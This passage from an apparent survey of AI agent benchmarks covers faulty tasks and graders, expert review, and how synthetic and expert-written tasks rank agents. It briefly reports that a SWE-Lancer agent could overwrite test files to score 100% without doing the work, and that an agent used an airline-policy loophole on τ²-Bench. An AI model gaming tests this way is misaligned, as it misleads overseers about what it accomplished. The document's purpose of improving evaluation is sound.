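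Even 16% is a serious problem when scores are near the top of the scale. If all 82 problems were impossible to pass fairly, the highest score a model could fairly get would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because models could reproduce some of its solutions from memory. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer mined tasks, as a replacement.

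Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first review, investigator agents examined the code and ran tests, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers were more likely to object that tests missed part of the requested feature. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither could find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

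A broken task can also be too easy. The best pass rate on the public set was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are not broken. So at least 105 of the passes were on tasks the engineers considered broken. In some cases the tests may have accepted an incomplete fix, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the description left out.

OpenAI attributes the faults to where the tasks come from. Developers write issues and tests to collaborate with each other, often after long discussions, and a test usually only has to confirm its author's change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. In February, it had cited its own GDPval as an example of a benchmark that experts write privately and trained graders score, and acknowledged that this approach is expensive.

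### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Writing tasks from scratch avoids inherited tests, but a grader can still be faulty in many other ways. Zhu and colleagues collected these faults in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The items on task validity include keeping the answers out of the agent's reach and checking that a reference solution works. The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. For example, a grader that compares databases should accept every final state that a successful agent could produce. The remaining items cover reporting, including statistical uncertainty, known faults and comparison with simple baselines.

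Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

In one audit, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The grader did not distinguish an agent that had read the policy and refused a request from one that had done nothing. Requiring a correct explanation to the customer could separate the two.

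Other faults came from the testing setup more than from the tasks themselves. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. In OSWorld's Chrome browser section, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because real websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. An expert in the field being tested might well miss either fault, because finding it takes knowledge of file permissions or web page code.

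Graders can also fail an agent for finding a better solution than the one intended. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-Bench while booking a flight. The run failed the test as written, although the customer got a better result than the intended solution would have given. Whether it should have passed depends on whom the agent serves, because an airline might not want its agent to use a loophole in its rules. The task writer had not anticipated this question, so the grading criteria did not cover it. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

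### What expert review catches and misses

Expert review removes many faults. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark covering eight professional fields, 71 experts examined 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 grading criteria. They recommended 3,842 changes to the criteria, about one for every eight. Vrdoljak and colleagues rejected submissions from practising engineers for reasons including four untested reference solutions and one impossible task.

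Many faults get through review. *Terminal-Bench 2.0* had 89 manually written tasks, each with a reference solution, and all had passed both human and model-assisted review. Terminal-Bench (2026) later fixed 28 of them, or 31%. Nine depended on outside software or websites that had since changed, and eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for Spark SQL, a different dialect.

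That 31% is close to the rate OpenAI estimated for the mined tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the audits used different methods and more than half of the Terminal-Bench faults came from ageing software or tight resource limits. Even so, a benchmark cannot be assumed sound just because experts wrote and reviewed it.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the order of 19 agents. The rank correlation between the old and new versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. Some of that agreement was inevitable, since 61 of the 89 tasks stayed the same. Still, the faults affected estimates of how much an agent can do far more than comparisons between agents.

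Experts miss some faults because they know the answer. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this solution fixation, in which task authors become attached to their own method and assume that their choices are obvious. The team used models to compare the instructions, reference solutions, graders and environments of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to validate. The comparison turned up 12 faults, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in a standard chemical notation, but the grader searched for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

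In another benchmark, BixBench, a reference solution silently dropped two biological samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models that Tu and colleagues used flagged this, but the experts who had re-reviewed the task missed it. The models were less reliable on conventions within a field. Together they exactly matched 20 of 24 problems that experts had corrected in BixBench, but the best single model matched only 13. The five-model check of 50 tasks cost less than $15, but it produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor warnings, so people still had to sort through them.

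A much larger audit suggests that such faults are widespread. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates of 38.4% for professional work and 13.2% for mathematics. These are rough estimates because the auditor makes mistakes. The researchers manually checked 11 of its findings on Terminal-Bench tasks that the maintainers had not fixed, and eight were clearly right. The researchers argue that experts often leave out context because they take it for granted. The high rate for professional work fits that explanation, but such tasks also need more complicated environments and graders, which could also explain the rate.

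After reviewing Terminal-Bench tasks, Bercovich concluded that knowing a field and writing a good test are different skills. A domain expert can recognise a pointless problem but may not foresee the many ways an agent could solve a task or cheat. An earlier version of the benchmark assigned reviewers at random, and they tidied up tasks competently but couldn't tell when the underlying idea was bad. Bercovich now recommends reviewers who have written a task before and could solve the one under review.

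Bercovich also suggests two experiments for disputed tasks. If a grader might accept only the task author's method, the reviewer can temporarily add that method to the instructions. If the agent still fails with this guidance, the grader is suspect. If the task author insists that a missing detail is standard in the field, the reviewer can add the detail and run the task again. If the pass rate jumps from almost zero to almost 100%, the task was testing knowledge of that one fact.

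One ExpertCrowd-SWE task would be a good candidate for an audit. It asks for a new export format in a compiler, a program that translates code, and all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. The task is possible, because its author's solution gets full marks. But the similar scores suggest that every model met the same small requirement and then failed at the same point, which could be a hard step or an unstated assumption. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan an independent audit of their graders but have not yet published one.

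Benchmark tasks still need repair after release. Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed eight between versions 3.0 and 4.0, even though version 3.0 was reviewed more strictly than its predecessors. Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases like software, so that users can tell whether a change requires rerunning the agents or only regrading their old work.

### Which tasks experts choose to write

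People write tasks about what they know, so even a benchmark with no faults can be narrow. People from AI and software wrote AgencyBench. Four of its six categories are game development, front-end development, back-end development and code generation. The other two are research and tool use through a common connection standard. A high score would be weak evidence of an agent's ability to do accounting or nursing administration.

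GDPval covers far more occupations, but its format leaves out important parts of them. It excludes tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Its prompts also give more context than many real requests. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what information it needed. Graders rated 89% of tasks in the published version as well specified. This helps make grading fair, but it also makes the tasks easier than jobs in which finding out what the client wants is a large part of the work.

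Selecting for difficulty narrows the sample further. Thirty-nine engineers contributed to ExpertCrowd-SWE, but after quality checks and selection for tasks that are hard for current leading models, the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% therefore does not estimate how well it would handle ordinary change requests. Keren and colleagues' synthetic tasks had the same limit because their airline customers were deliberately difficult.

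The choice of tasks also affects the score more than chance variation between runs does. Vrdoljak and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs on the same tasks would move a model's score by at most about two percentage points, while a different but equally reasonable set of 100 tasks could move it by three to six. That calculation treats the tasks as independent. But each author wrote about six tasks on average, and some of these probably share the author's habits and favourite problems, so the real uncertainty is likely to be larger.

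## Do synthetic and expert-written tasks rank agents the same way?

Synthetic and expert-written tasks usually agree on which agents are far ahead or far behind. They often disagree on the order of agents with similar ability, and scores on the two types of task can differ widely. Some of the evidence comes from agents, and some comes from simpler systems that answer questions or search documents.

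### Three kinds of agreement

Two benchmarks can agree on an agent's score, on how a group of agents rank, or on which weaknesses an agent has. A company deciding whether an agent can handle its customers needs an accurate score. A developer choosing between two versions of an agent needs only the correct ranking, and one deciding what to fix needs to know the agent's real weaknesses.

Suppose four agents have these pass rates:

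| Agent | Expert-written tasks | Synthetic tasks | Expert rank | Synthetic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 85% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 75% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 40% | 80% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 30% | 60% | 4 | 4 |

The scores differ by 30 points on average, but only B and C change places in the ranking. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the number of pairs of agents in the same order on both benchmarks, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four agents make six pairs, and only one is in opposite orders, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

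Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, depends on how far each agent moves between the two rankings. If *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and *n* is the number of agents, then ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)) when there are no ties. B and C each move one place, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The same swap gives a τ of 0.67 and a ρ of 0.8, so a τ from one paper is not comparable with a ρ from another.

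Both measures are coarse when there are few agents. With four, τ can take only seven values, the highest two being 0.67 and 1. A benchmark that ordered four agents at random would match the expert order one time in 24 and reach a τ of at least 0.67 one time in six. Both measures also ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so swapping two adjacent agents counts the same whether they are half a point or 30 points apart.

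How closely two rankings agree can also depend on which systems are compared. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) compared how two text-classification tasks ranked the same models. The correlation was 0.45 across the first nine models to finish, all of them small, and 0.82 across all 24.

### Agents on physics tasks

Cai and colleagues ran the same agents on their 37 expert-written physics tasks and on 47 tasks from their automated pipeline. They call the pipeline's tasks semi-synthetic because people chose the source papers. In the expert-written tasks, an agent takes measurements with simulated instruments that replay recorded data, then interprets the results. In one task, the agent scans a chromium oxide surface, counts the flat terraces and measures the height of the steps between them. The correct answer is nine terraces, with steps about 0.454 nanometres high. A model scores each run from 0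 to 4 against a rubric.

To write a semi-synthetic task, a model first summarises a paper's goal, methods and claims, then picks a scientific question. Next, it selects one slice of the paper's data and states what that slice can and cannot support. Finally, it writes the prompt, answer and rubric. This keeps the question from going beyond the evidence, but limits each task to what a single slice can answer.

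Across nine agent configurations, the mean score was 1.88 on the expert-written tasks and 3.07 on the semi-synthetic ones. A lenient grader is unlikely to explain a gap that large. When a second model regraded 207 of the expert-task runs, it gave the same score 79% of the time, and its scores were only 0.16 points higher on average.

The four Claude models ranked in the same order on the synthetic and expert-written tasks, with Opus 4.6 first, followed by Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that automated tasks can still be used to tell agents apart. The evidence is weak, because all four models come from one company and most people would have guessed their order. The researchers make no similar claim for the five OpenAI configurations and give no rank correlation for all nine.

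The ranking from the expert-written tasks is itself uncertain, because only 17 of the 45 pairs of configurations differed by a statistically reliable amount. Some of the OpenAI configurations used the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, and the extra effort added only about 0.1 points, which could be chance. Where there are too few expert-written tasks to establish a difference, nobody can check whether synthetic tasks reproduce it.

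It is unclear whether the two sets expose the same weaknesses. On the expert-written tasks, every configuration met 70% to 83% of the rubric criteria for taking measurements, but only 28% to 46% of those for analysis. Cai and colleagues think the semi-synthetic scores were higher because those tasks needed narrower analysis and fewer expert judgements in sequence. If so, the semi-synthetic tasks are easiest where agents are weakest, and a laboratory that relied on them would underestimate that weakness. Cai and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for the semi-synthetic tasks, so their explanation is untested.

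The way a task presents its data can change what agents appear to be weak at. When agents received a clean dataset instead of instruments, the share of analysis criteria they met rose by 26 percentage points on average. Opus 4.6 went from 46% to 79%, and GPT-5.3-codex from 44% to 81%. Much of what looked like poor physics therefore came from having to plan, run and keep track of a long measurement session. A task generator that supplies clean data removes that difficulty, even if its designers don't intend it to.

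### Agents on biology and materials tasks

Generated tasks can also be harder than human-written ones. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to generate separate sets of 50 tasks in each of three fields, starting from existing benchmarks and published research. Each generator attempted its own draft tasks several times. A judge model looked for shortcuts in those attempts, and the generator revised the task for up to ten rounds to make it difficult but still checkable.

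In one biology task, an agent counts molecules by counting the distinct DNA barcodes attached to them. In the first draft of the task, a simple count gave the right answer. The revised data included sequencing errors, so the agent had to work out which barcodes were faulty copies of others. In all three attempts, the agent counted the faulty copies as separate molecules.

Ten agents averaged 79.8% on the original human-written biology benchmark, 57.4% on the tasks Opus generated and 74.1% on those Sol generated. The rank correlation (ρ) between the human-written benchmark and each generated set, calculated from the published scores, is 0.76, with eight of the 45 pairs of agents in reversed order. Most of that agreement comes from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which came first and second on all three sets, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which came last. Among the other seven agents, the correlation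 is only 0.29 for either generated set.

The two generated sets have a correlation of 0.93 with each other, so agreement between synthetic benchmarks is poor evidence that they match human-written tasks. Test conditions may explain part of this pattern, because six of the ten scores on the human-written biology tasks came from a public leaderboard, where the agents' reasoning effort was different or unknown. With only 50 tasks in each generated set, some swaps in rank between agents with close scores are also probably due to chance.

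In materials science, the generated sets separated agents better than the human-written benchmark, on which all ten agents scored between 92.7% and 97.7%. Haiku 4.5 scored 93.7% on the human-written benchmark, but 21.3% and 29.3% on the generated sets. A low rank correlation in this field would be little evidence about the quality of the generated tasks, because the human-written scores are too close to rank the agents clearly.

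### Evidence from question answering and search

Question-answering systems take few or no actions, so studies of them cannot settle how synthetic tasks rank agents. But these studies can compare synthetic and human-written questions more closely, because researchers can give a model the same instructions they give human question writers.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. One passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly everything a man owned except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. DROP tests whether a model can count, compare and do arithmetic using information in a passage. The researchers revised their prompts many times and discarded invalid items. Three people then answered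 each generated question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which at least two people gave the same answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

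CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and DROP scores measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On DROP, the generated questions raised scores by 17 to 24 points but left the order of the five models unchanged. On CondaQA, scores rose by about seven points on average, but GPT-4o moved from last place to first and τ was −0.2. The size of the increase in scores is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the order of the models will change.

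The generated tests were easier on some measures but not all. CondaQA also has a stricter score, which requires a model to answer the same question correctly for all four versions of a passage. On that score, Llama fell from 51.2% on the original test to 36.4% on the generated one, and from first place to last.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) suggests that whether synthetic and human-written questions rank systems the same way depends on how the systems differ. The study covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and passes what it finds to a model, which writes the answer. GPT-4o wrote questions for four document collections that already had questions from people. Two of the collections were public, and two held real queries to in-house assistants at the software company Pega.

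The researchers first kept the model fixed and compared four search settings. Three passed the model at most one, five or ten passages that met a minimum relevance, and the fourth passed it ten regardless of relevance. The human and synthetic questions ranked these settings similarly. The average τ was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, and 0.67 when they scored answers by similarity of meaning. They then kept the search fixed and compared five models. These rankings differed substantially between the two sets of questions, and some values of τ were negative.

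The success with search settings is less impressive because retrieving more passages generally helped on both sets of questions, and that pattern alone was enough to get most of the order right. Still, a developer tuning one part of a system has better reason to trust synthetic questions than a buyer choosing between models.

Even where the synthetic and human questions ranked the settings in the same order, they revealed different weaknesses. One measure was whether the search placed the most useful passages at the top. On the synthetic questions, this score was high in every setting because the best passage usually contained the whole answer. But on most of the human question sets, the setting that retrieved only one passage did clearly worse. A developer with only the synthetic questions might have concluded that the search needed no more work.

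### The choice of generator

The model that writes the questions can make the difference between a useful ranking and a nearly random one. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had 13 models write questions from the source passages of 12 existing datasets. They then compared how the generated and human questions ranked 13 models, which had to answer without seeing the passages. These are the values of ρ for some of the generators:

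| Question writer | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, mixed | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The paper's headline correlation of 0.91 applies only to multiple-choice questions. Agents normally produce an answer or an action without a list of options, so the open-ended figures are more relevant to them. The wide range of tested models, from very small ones to GPT-4.1, also makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

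A model partly wrote the human questions in this study. It reworded most of them so that they made sense without the passage, and it wrote the wrong options for the multiple-choice versions. This could make the human and generated sets more alike, although Majurski and Matuszek report that using a different model for the rewording made little difference.

Stronger models did not always generate better questions. The questions from gpt-4.1-mini contained so much detail that nearly every model scored close to 100%, so the scores barely separated the models. Mixing questions from five generators worked about as well as using the best one for multiple choice, but clearly worse than using gemma-3-27b alone for open-ended questions. A mixture is safer for a team that doesn't know in advance which generator will do well.

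The researchers also generated questions from textbooks in six subjects covered by MMLU-Pro, a widely used academic exam for models. The new questions covered different topics from the originals but ranked models similarly (ρ = 0.83). The researchers read 120 of the questions and found 111 completely accurate. YourBench, a related project, did something similar with MMLU, an earlier version of the exam.

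### How far human-made benchmarks agree with each other

A correlation of 0.8 is easier to judge when compared with the correlation between two human-made benchmarks. Bommarito provides such a comparison for embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for search and classification. Bommarito ranked 24 of these models by how well they identified the subjects of documents in SHELF, a set of 62,899 documents that language models wrote to fit library categories such as subject and genre. Bommarito then repeated the test on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and on real library catalogue records.

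The correlation with SHELF was 0.87 for the Gutenberg passages and 0.77 for the catalogue records. The two human-made collections had a correlation of 0.96 with each other, so the synthetic documents seem to match each of them less closely than they match each other. But even with 24 models, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the range for the catalogue records runs from 0.43 to 0.96.

Because of an earlier test, Bommarito had expected the rankings to agree on classification. Bommarito set a pass mark of 0.6 before trying three other types of task, and all three met it on both human-made collections. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one convenient choice of task, although all the tasks concern a document's subject and use the same documents.

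A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.88 out of 1 when Bommarito trained and tested it on SHELF, but only 0.32 when it was tested on Gutenberg passages. Scores also dropped between the human-made collections, where a classifier trained on Gutenberg scored 0.21 on the catalogue records. A score on one collection may therefore be a poor estimate of performance on another, even when both are human-made.

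### Why generated questions change scores and rankings

A model that writes questions from a passage tends to ask about something the passage plainly states and to add enough detail to leave only one possible answer. In an example from Majurski and Matuszek, the passage gives the year French ships defended the fortress of Louisbourg. The generated question asks for that year and repeats the fortress's location and strategic importance from the same sentence. Longer generated questions tended to be easier, perhaps because the extra detail helps a model recall the fact.

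Human questions are often vaguer than generated ones because people don't know what the source contains. In the study by van Elburg and colleagues, one person asked how many state parks Virginia has. A good answer has to mention dates, since there were six in 1936 and 38 by 2016. A generated question for the same dataset, about which award an actor won at a particular festival in 2009, needs no interpretation.

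A clue that helps every system equally raises the scores without changing the ranking. SHELF's documents are more likely than Gutenberg passages to name their own subject category. When Bommarito deleted the words that revealed a document's labels, the average classification score fell from 0.80 to 0.76, but the system rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.987. Deleting the same number of random words had almost no effect on the average score or the ranking.

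Rankings change when a clue helps some systems more than others. Models probably differ in how well they handle vague requests, so a benchmark without vague requests hides that difference. This may explain why synthetic questions ranked search settings better than they ranked models. All four settings used the same model, so simpler questions would have affected them in much the same way.

Tasks written by a model might also favour similar models. van Elburg and colleagues suspect that reference answers written by GPT-4o favoured GPT-4o's style, but they did not test this separately. In Gill and colleagues' results, GPT-4o and o3-mini gained the most from GPT-4-Turbo's version of CondaQA, but GPT-4-Turbo gained only three points, less than Qwen. On DROP, OpenAI's three models gained no more on average than the other two. Bommarito had four language models classify the documents and found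 no consistent advantage on text from a model's own family, with differences ranging from 5 percentage points worse to 3 points better. Bommarito also cites earlier research in which search models strongly favoured machine-written text over equivalent human text, so a bias could favour one type of system without favouring one company.

Filtering for difficulty can reverse the bias, so that a model does worse on the tasks it generated. Kim and colleagues had each generator revise its tasks until they were hard for it, which selects for that model's particular weaknesses. In materials science, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third of ten on Opus 4.8's tasks but tied for seventh on its own, and Opus 4.8 scored 88% on Sol's tasks but 62% on its own. In biology, Opus 4.8 ranked fourth on the human-written tasks and eighth on its own.

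A pipeline that keeps only tasks its generator can solve might have the opposite effect. In either case, the fairest ranking leaves out the model that wrote and filtered the tasks. If that model must be included, evaluators can generate a second set of tasks with another company's model to see how much its rank depends on which model wrote the tasks.

### Measuring how well synthetic data matches real data

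A team with some real examples can check a synthetic set before relying on it. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of validity, fidelity and diversity for conversations in which an agent uses tools.

Validity is the share of synthetic examples whose stored tool calls or final answer do what the user asked. A model judges this unless the team has a rule that can check it. In a test on 100 examples, the model's agreement with human reviewers had a kappa of only 0.61, so a high validity rate still needs some human checking.

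Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data resembles the real data. One measure adds up the absolute differences in each tool's share of calls and halves the total. If search, filter and save make up 50%, 30% and 20% of real calls but 70%, 20% and 10% of synthetic ones, the distance is (20 + 10 + 10)/2, or 20 percentage points. Other measures compare the wording of requests, the number of tool calls and which tool tends to follow which.

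Measuring diversity does not require any real data. The main measure, the Vendi score, works like a count of the different examples in a set. It uses a matrix of the similarities between every pair of examples, with each entry divided by the number of examples, *m*. If the eigenvalues of this matrix are λ₁ to λₘ, the score is exp(−Σλᵢ log λᵢ). It equals 1 when all the examples are identical and *m* when no two are at all similar.

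SynAE also runs agents on both sets and compares the results. If agent *j* has success rate *sⱼ* on the real tasks and *s′ⱼ* on the synthetic ones, then for *h* agents:

Task Difficulty Difference = (1/*h*) Σⱼ |*sⱼ* − *s′ⱼ*|

Ranking Divergence is Spearman's ρ between the two agent rankings, so a higher value means closer agreement, despite the name. For agents A to D in the first table, the difficulty difference is (25 + 25 + 40 + 30)/4 = 30 points and Ranking Divergence is 0.8. SynAE can also score tool calls and final answers separately, which gives a rough check on whether the two task sets reveal the same weaknesses.

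Wang and colleagues tested the measures by damaging existing benchmarks in controlled ways. One benchmark had 225 conversations about tourist attractions, and three small models acted as the agents.

| Synthetic version | Difficulty difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the words masked, then filled in by a model | 16 points | 1.0 |
| Conversations written by a model without any examples | 3 points | 0.5 |
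| One conversation repeated 225 times | 18 points | 1.0 |

The version with the closest scores ranked the agents in the wrong order, while a set made by repeating a single conversation ranked them correctly. A random ordering of three agents has a one in six chance of matching the expected order, so a perfect correlation is weak evidence here. The requests in the repeated set had a Vendi score of exactly 1, which means they were all identical.

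Improving one property can damage another. In a case study, Wang and colleagues removed most of the requests for certain kinds of attraction and then tried to restore the variety. They first changed keywords in the remaining requests, for example from art to sport. Diversity rose from 0.48 to 0.65 on their combined scale, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82 because in some altered conversations the assistant still offered museums and concerts. They then had GPT-4o-mini write whole new conversations, which raised diversity to 0.70 and kept validity at 0.99.

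These checks depend on the quality of the real data used for comparison. If a company's stored conversations contain no angry customers, a synthetic set without any will score well on fidelity. The measures also compare only recorded conversations. Wang and colleagues leave tasks in interactive environments, such as a working shop database, to future research.

### Why judges' preferences do not settle the question

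Asking a judge to compare the quality of tasks takes less compute than running many agents on both sets. Kim and colleagues had two models rate human-written and generated tasks from 1 to 5 on whether the answer can be checked, whether the task is useful to science, and whether it suits an agent. The generated tasks had higher average ratings in all three fields. In biology, the averages were 3.18 for human-written tasks, 3.93 for tasks generated by Opus, and 4.28 for tasks generated by Sol.

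The judges were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also generated the tasks. Even if neither favoured its own tasks, both may apply similar standards for what makes a good scientific task. The criteria also resemble the task-generation instructions, which specified checkable problems that require several steps and repeated examination of the data. A high rating may therefore show only that the generator followed its instructions.

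In materials science, the human-written questions had a lower average score than the generated sets but scored higher for being checkable, at 4.76 against 3.49 and 3.93. Their average was lower because the judges gave them less than 1.5 for both usefulness and suitability for agents. Those low ratings may be fair, since many of the questions came from the code and documentation of a software library. But a buyer who cares most about correct grading would still choose the human-written questions.

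In biology, the rating rules may have put the human-written tasks at a disadvantage. The judges had to decide whether an answer could be checked from the files provided, but the original benchmark expects agents to consult outside scientific resources. A task that requires finding the right database could therefore lose marks.

Independent human judges would remove the conflict of interest, but they may still prefer generated items that change how models rank. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-technology researchers to compare human and generated items without telling them which was which. The researchers often preferred the generated ones, which followed the written guidelines more closely. For CondaQA, they preferred the generated question in 35.5% of pairs and the human one in 32.3%, and rated the rest as equally good or equally bad. The preference grew to 53.3% against 20.0% in pairs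 where a researcher and one of the paper's authors both considered the generated question valid. Yet the generated version of CondaQA moved GPT-4o from last place to first.

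## Does an elaborate agent beat a model with simple tools?

Synthetic and expert-written tasks both score a whole agent, so evaluators measure the harness's contribution by running the same model in a simpler harness on the same tasks. On recent coding benchmarks, a model with only a command line usually scores within a few points of the same model in a much larger harness. On unfamiliar games and some web and literature-search tasks, a specialised harness can add ten points or more.

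### What each baseline isolates

| Baseline | What it does | What its score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | Ends the run at once and changes nothing | How many tasks the grader passes without any work |
| Model without tools | Answers from the prompt alone | How much the model can recall, reason out or guess |
| One-tool loop | Reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats | How much the model achieves once it can act |
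| Repeated one-tool loop | Makes several attempts, for the same total cost as the elaborate agent | How much the extra money would have bought without a better design |

An agent that does nothing should score zero. When it scores higher, as on τ-bench's airline tasks, the benchmark's other scores are hard to interpret. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that an empty submission fails all 642 tasks in their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro and that the reference solutions pass them all. Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition in *SWE-Serve* for their 53 tasks, which come from changes to SGLang, a program for running language models. The unchanged code had to fail every test of the new behaviour and pass every test of the existing behaviour. The passes show that the test environment works, so the failures probably come from the missing feature.

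A model without tools is a useful baseline when the task ends in a written answer. If it does well on research questions, it may be answering from memory, so DRBENCHER's pipeline drops questions that its model can usually answer that way. A model without tools cannot edit a file or change a database, so it is of little use as a baseline for most office and programming tasks.

The usual simple baseline is a ReAct (reasoning and acting) loop. The model writes out its reasoning and calls a tool, the harness adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues until it submits its work. A widely used version for programming, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines of Python, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026). The agent's only tool is the Bash command line, which the model can use to search code, edit files,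 run tests and write new programs.

### Repeated attempts at the same cost

Elaborate agents often cost several times as much to run as simple ones. Suppose an elaborate agent costs $2 per task and a simple baseline costs $0.40. Matching their budgets means giving the baseline five attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

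1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the baseline passes each task with probability *p* = 0.3, the chance that at least one of *k* = 5 independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. An elaborate agent that passed 60% of tasks would score twice as high as the baseline with one attempt, but lower than the baseline with five.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real tasks differ in difficulty. If the baseline solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the rest, its average success rate is still 30%, but five attempts raise it only to 49%.

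It also assumes a checker that can identify a correct attempt. Choosing one of the five at random would leave the pass rate at 30%. If a checker accepted every correct attempt and 20% of wrong ones, and the agent submitted the first accepted attempt, the pass rate would be about 64%. Majority voting can do worse than a single attempt. If all the wrong attempts give the same answer, the correct answer wins a vote of five only 16% of the time.

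Only some kinds of work have such a checker. A programmer may already have tests for the feature they want, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a report is persuasive. Repetition also requires a way to undo failed attempts, so it suits rewriting a function but not sending a customer a refund.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison in *AI Agents That Matter*, rerunning three published agents alongside much simpler baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, test their own code and respond to failures by debugging it, searching for alternatives or reflecting on what went wrong. One baseline simply called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests, making the output slightly more random each time. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best published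 agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than this baseline, and LATS cost over 50 times as much.

Those models are now old. HumanEval also suits retrying unusually well, because Kapoor and colleagues used a version with example tests for every problem. They thought planning and reflection might help on harder programming tasks. Their lasting result is that none of the papers they knew of had compared an elaborate agent with these cheap alternatives.

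### Cost-accuracy frontiers

Giving every agent exactly the same budget is rarely practical, so evaluators can plot each agent's accuracy against its cost and look for the frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both measures.

Suppose agent A passes 40% of tasks at $1 each and agent B passes 60% at $3 each. If a user randomly sends half of the tasks to each agent, the expected pass rate is 50% at an average cost of $2 per task. An agent that passes 48% at $2 is therefore below the frontier, even though neither A nor B beats it on both cost and accuracy. A very cheap agent can be on the frontier and still be too inaccurate to use.

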